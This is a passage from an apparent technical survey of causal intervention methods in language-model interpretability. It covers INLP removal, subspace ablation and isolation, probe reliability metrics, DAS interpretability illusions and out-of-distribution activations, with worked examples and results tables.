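| Negated, about cars | (2, −1) | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Affirmative, about trains | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Affirmative, about cars | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−2, 0) |

Removing the negation information makes the activations of negated and affirmative sentences on the same topic identical, so any later layer that depends on negation can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

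Removing one classifier's direction isn't always enough to make two groups indistinguishable. Suppose the negated sentences have the activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the affirmative ones (−3, −1) and (−1, −1). The classifier that leaves the widest gap between the groups has the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Removing it moves (3, 1) to (1, −1) and (−3, −1) to (−1, 1), and sends the other two to (0, 0), so a second classifier can still get three of the four right. Removing the second classifier's direction as well sends all four to (0, 0). Removing the mean-difference direction instead, which is proportional to (2, 1), would have made the groups indistinguishable in one step.

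### A removal test that failed its own check

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) applied INLP to natural logic, where theory predicts what removing information should do. Each hypothesis in their dataset is the premise with a noun phrase replaced by a more general, more specific or unrelated one. The label depends only on the relation between the two phrases and the monotonicity of the context. The researchers tested five versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, all trained on NLI, and intervened on the final vector that each model passes to its classification head.

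The table gives results for the two most accurate models, which differ in their extra training. Each cell shows the probe's accuracy before and after removal, followed by the change in NLI accuracy, which started at about 80%.

| Property removed | RoBERTa, extra training on HELP | RoBERTa, double fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical relation | 80.6 → 40.2; +0.1 | 62.7 → 26.2; +0.1 |
| Monotonicity | 87.7 → 41.4; −0.1 | 89.8 → 46.5; 0.0 |
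| Both combined | 64.5 → 20.5; +0.3 | 57.6 → 8.1; −1.7 |
| The label itself | 78.1 → 40.6; −1.6 | 82.8 → 57.9; −16.5 |

The last row shows that these results are not reliable evidence that the models can do NLI without either of the properties that determine the answer. Removing information about the label should have ruined the models' accuracy, but it lowered the first model's by only 1.6 points. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that a lack of effect after removal does not show that a model ignores a property. The other model is a partial exception, since its accuracy fell by 16.5 points.

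The researchers attribute this to the size of the space. INLP removes few directions when a property has only two or three values, and the rest of the activation may contain the same information in other forms. An invented example shows that a small deletion can have little effect. Suppose 100 coordinates each equal the label, +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. One coordinate predicts the label correctly 58% of the time, and the sum of all 100 does so 97.7% of the time. Deleting any ten coordinates lowers the sum's accuracy only to 97.1%.

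However, a good probe would find the sum, and removing that single direction would erase the label. This doesn't explain why the probes failed when the classification head succeeded. The paper describes the head's final layer as linear. If the whole head were linear, its 78% accuracy would show that the label was still linearly readable and that the probes missed it, perhaps because they had far less training data than the head. It is also quite possible that the head used the information nonlinearly, since the standard RoBERTa head includes a nonlinear step before its last layer.

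The opposite test, which Rozanova and colleagues call *mnestic probing*, gave more sensible results. NLI accuracy rose steeply as they restored the probes' directions for the label or for both properties combined, and almost as steeply when they restored those for the lexical relation. For monotonicity, it rose only slightly faster than with random directions. The task may explain part of the gap between the lexical relation and monotonicity, because an unrelated noun rules out entailment in any context, whereas monotonicity matters only in combination with the lexical relation.

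Results with random directions also varied widely, as three directions were sometimes enough to match the full model and sometimes far too few. If a study compares its result with a single random draw, its conclusion could therefore depend on chance.

### Removing a larger subspace from Llama 3.1 70B

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing many more directions from a much larger model had clear effects. The prompts contain up to 48 solved examples followed by a new query. In the main task, the model gives the word that matches a definition ("raisin" for "dried grape"), and in another it gives a word's antonym ("easy" for "difficult").

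At the last token, they looked for directions along which activations vary from query to query in a similar way across the later layers. In the definition task, this gave a subspace of about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, the two interventions are

$$h \leftarrow (I - P)\,h \quad \text{(ablation)}, \qquad h \leftarrow P\,h \quad \text{(isolation)}.$$

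In the most affected layers, ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1, which cut its probability to less than 37% of the original value. Removing a random subspace of equal size had little effect. Isolation deleted about 86% of the dimensions, yet performance stayed close to normal in most layers. Xu and colleagues report the same pattern for antonyms.

The model often still answered correctly after ablation, and ablation did less damage when the prompt included more examples. The researchers suggest that the model has redundant or backup routes to the answer. In Qwen2.5 3B, the smallest model tested, random subspaces often had at least as much effect as the chosen one.

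These results provide little evidence about whether the model represents antonymy as an operation. The researchers found the subspace by centring the activations of many queries within one task, which removes anything that all antonym prompts share, including an instruction to "take the opposite". What remains distinguishes "difficult" from "true", or "easy" from "false". The experiment therefore shows that the model's answer depends on a subspace containing information about the particular query.

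The random control also favours the main result. The search tends to choose high-variance directions, so ablating the chosen subspace removes much more of the activation's variation than ablating a random one. A fairer control would remove an equal amount of variation from other directions, or use the subspace from a different task.

Xu and colleagues also took the difference between two queries' activations under one set of solved examples, used a learned rotation to fit it to the subspace for another set, and added it to the activations there. At layer 44, this shifted the log-probability gap between the two answers by 17.1 towards the new answer, almost as much as when the difference was computed and added under the same examples. A difference in content can thus keep its effect in a new context, at least after such a rotation.

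### Measuring whether an intervention does its job

A removal experiment is easier to interpret if the researcher can check what the intervention removed. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures. *Completeness* is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity* is how well it leaves other properties unchanged. (This selectivity differs from the selectivity ratio of an operation subspace.) The paper uses separately trained validation probes to measure both.

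Write $\hat{P}$ for the validation probe's probabilities after the intervention, $P^*$ for the ideal ones, and $\delta$ for half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If the intervention changes a property from one value to another, completeness is

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*).$$

If it removes a property with $k$ possible values, the ideal is an equal probability for each, and

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, P^*).$$

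Suppose an intervention should change a subject from singular to plural. If the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the intervention should instead erase number and the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8, completeness is only 0.4. Selectivity similarly measures how little the intervention changes the probe's probabilities for another property. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

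Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the model must choose between "locks" and "lock". Each method was meant to target the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without affecting that of "keys", the noun nearer the verb. The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in the last layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
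|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | moves the activation to the other side of INLP's classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | takes one gradient step against a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | combines several gradient attacks on the probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | takes repeated gradient steps against the probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | deletes the classifiers' directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
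| RLACE | deletes a small subspace chosen to defeat linear classifiers | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between them comes from AlterRep replacing a property's value where INLP deletes it. Canby and colleagues point out that the subject of an English sentence can be plural but can't lack grammatical number. Deletion may therefore produce activations unlike any that the model or the validation probe has seen. AlterRep also reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero at most settings, as expected if the model uses the property and the intervention reverses it.

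The low completeness of the deletion methods may partly come from the formula. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every sentence after deletion, it can no longer distinguish singular from plural. The deletion has removed the information that probe used, but its completeness score would be only 0.2. A better test would check whether the probe can still distinguish the two groups after deletion.

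No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, so a ranking of methods from the last layer may not hold in the layers where a model first processes "not".

*Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention* (HDMI), from *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026), changes the activation without a probe to guide it. It moves the activation along the gradient of the logit difference between the desired answer and the original one. In the last layer, ignoring normalisation, this gradient is $w_i - w_j$, the difference between the two answers' unembedding vectors. On agreement sentences like those above, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, against 0.77 for AlterRep, 0.47 for PGD and 0.42 for FGSM.

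HDMI works well for controlling a model's answer, but it is poorly suited to finding out how the model reached that answer. It is designed to push the model towards whichever token the researcher names, whether or not the model derives that token from the property under study. The reliability score doesn't reveal this problem because plural subjects take plural verbs, so a last-layer probe for the number of either word can succeed by detecting the number of the other.

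The CausalGym benchmark from Arora and colleagues instead scores methods by their effect on the model's output. The next table shows how much swaps along one direction shifted the log-odds towards the intended answer, on average, in Pythia 6.9B, the largest model tested. The adjusted score discounts a method's ability to make the model give arbitrary answers.

| Source of the direction | Effect | Adjusted |
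|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Two clusters found without labels (k-means) | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variation (PCA) | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS always has the largest raw effect, but linear probes have the best adjusted score in every model with at least 160 million parameters. In the three largest models, the mean difference also has a better adjusted score than DAS. Linear discriminant analysis rescales the mean difference to separate the groups better, but loses nearly all of the effect.

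### Can a subspace work for the wrong reason?

Discounting arbitrary answers does not remove a deeper worry about learned subspaces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can produce exactly the predicted answer through a route that the model normally leaves inactive. Such a subspace combines two perpendicular directions:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right).$$

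The two inputs produce different activations along $v_{\text{disconnected}}$, but downstream components don't use that direction. Their activations are the same along $v_{\text{dormant}}$, although changing the activation in that direction would affect the output.

Take an invented component with one coordinate for each direction. Its activation is (−1, 0) for an affirmative sentence and (1, 0) for a negated one, and later layers read only the second coordinate. This component therefore plays no part in how the model handles negation. Now swap only the part along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the negated sentence into the affirmative one:

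$$(-1, 0) + \left[\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]\tfrac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the component had carried the negation. DAS searches for directions with exactly this effect. Makelov and colleagues report a real example from a task about names in a sentence. DAS identified a direction inside an MLP that seemed to encode a name's position, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task.

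In the invented example, swapping the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. A subspace swap that works much better than a whole-activation swap is therefore a warning sign. Doan and colleagues scrambled the subspace to test whether their models depended on it. This is a weaker safeguard, because scrambling would also switch on the second coordinate in the example and damage the answers. However, Doan and colleagues made their swaps in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely than inside an MLP.

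Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Both sides accept that these illusions can exist, so they now disagree mainly about how often they occur in ordinary experiments.

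### Activations outside their normal range

The same problem can arise without any learned subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that mean-difference interventions, sparse autoencoders and DAS all produced activations outside the model's natural distribution. Even combining two normal activations can produce an abnormal one. If normal activations fill a circle of radius $r$ around their average, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is 41% further from the centre than the edge is.

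Grant and colleagues call a shift harmless if later layers ignore it, and *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway that undermines the researcher's claim. Their worked example uses a mean difference, the same kind of vector that contrastive studies add. A small network answers "A" if any of three units is positive, and "B" otherwise:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)$$
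$$u_3 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

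Steering succeeds on both B inputs. In one case it works through $u_1$, which the network also uses for real A inputs, and in the other it works only through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input. A flip rate of 100% would not distinguish these cases. Nguyen and colleagues needed large pushes to insert a negation, so there is a serious possibility that their steering also worked through a mechanism that natural inputs don't activate.

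Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps each swapped activation close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. They stress that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the danger by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 7B. Each pathway was inactive on all the benchmark prompts, so the models' normal answers did not change. They then switched it off after an intervention to test whether the intervention had depended on it. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she".

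For the three easier-to-detect types of pathway, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task came mostly through the planted route. On agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 Small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5 7B. Distance from natural activations did not help identify these cases. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, because the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

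Liu and Chen had more success looking downstream. They limited each later MLP neuron to its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside that range. The main exception was DAS in Qwen2.5 7B when they barred it from using the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on agreement looked suspicious, but nobody can confirm this without a known pathway to switch off.

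These low rates are reassuring for ordinary swaps, but only about errors that push single neurons out of their normal range. The test detected 80% to 94% of planted cases of this kind, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. It also covered only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss hidden pathways that run through attention. Neither task involved negation.

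On GPT-2 Small, penalising abnormal downstream activity during DAS training cut the share of misleading successes on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped little when the researchers kept DAS away from the genuine directions, since 92–100% of the remaining successes still used the planted route.

### What each intervention can establish

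The table sets out how to read each kind of intervention on a semantic operation.

| Intervention | What a positive result shows | What a null result shows | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with an activation difference | The direction can push the output as intended | Little if the push was too weak, as in the disputed result for Gemma 3 4B | Strengths scaled to real differences; directions for the label and for other operations |
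| Swapping a whole activation | The location holds enough information to change the answer | Other locations may hold the same information | Sources whose own answer differs from the predicted one |
| Swapping a learned subspace | The subspace can control the answer as the account predicts | The search may have missed a suitable subspace | Sources that separate rival accounts, as in the Polarity Composition study; arbitrary answers; a test for hidden pathways |
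| Patching a head or MLP | Its output carries part of the edit's effect | Another component may do the same job | Patching in both directions; random components from the same layers |
| Ablating a head or MLP | The answer depends on the component, perhaps for a general reason | A backup component may have taken over | Unrelated tasks; random components from the same layers |
| Removing a property's directions | The answer depends on something in those directions | Very little in a large space | Removing the label as a check; other directions with equal variation |
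| Keeping only a property's directions | Those directions are enough for the answer | The model also needs other information | Many random subspaces of equal size |
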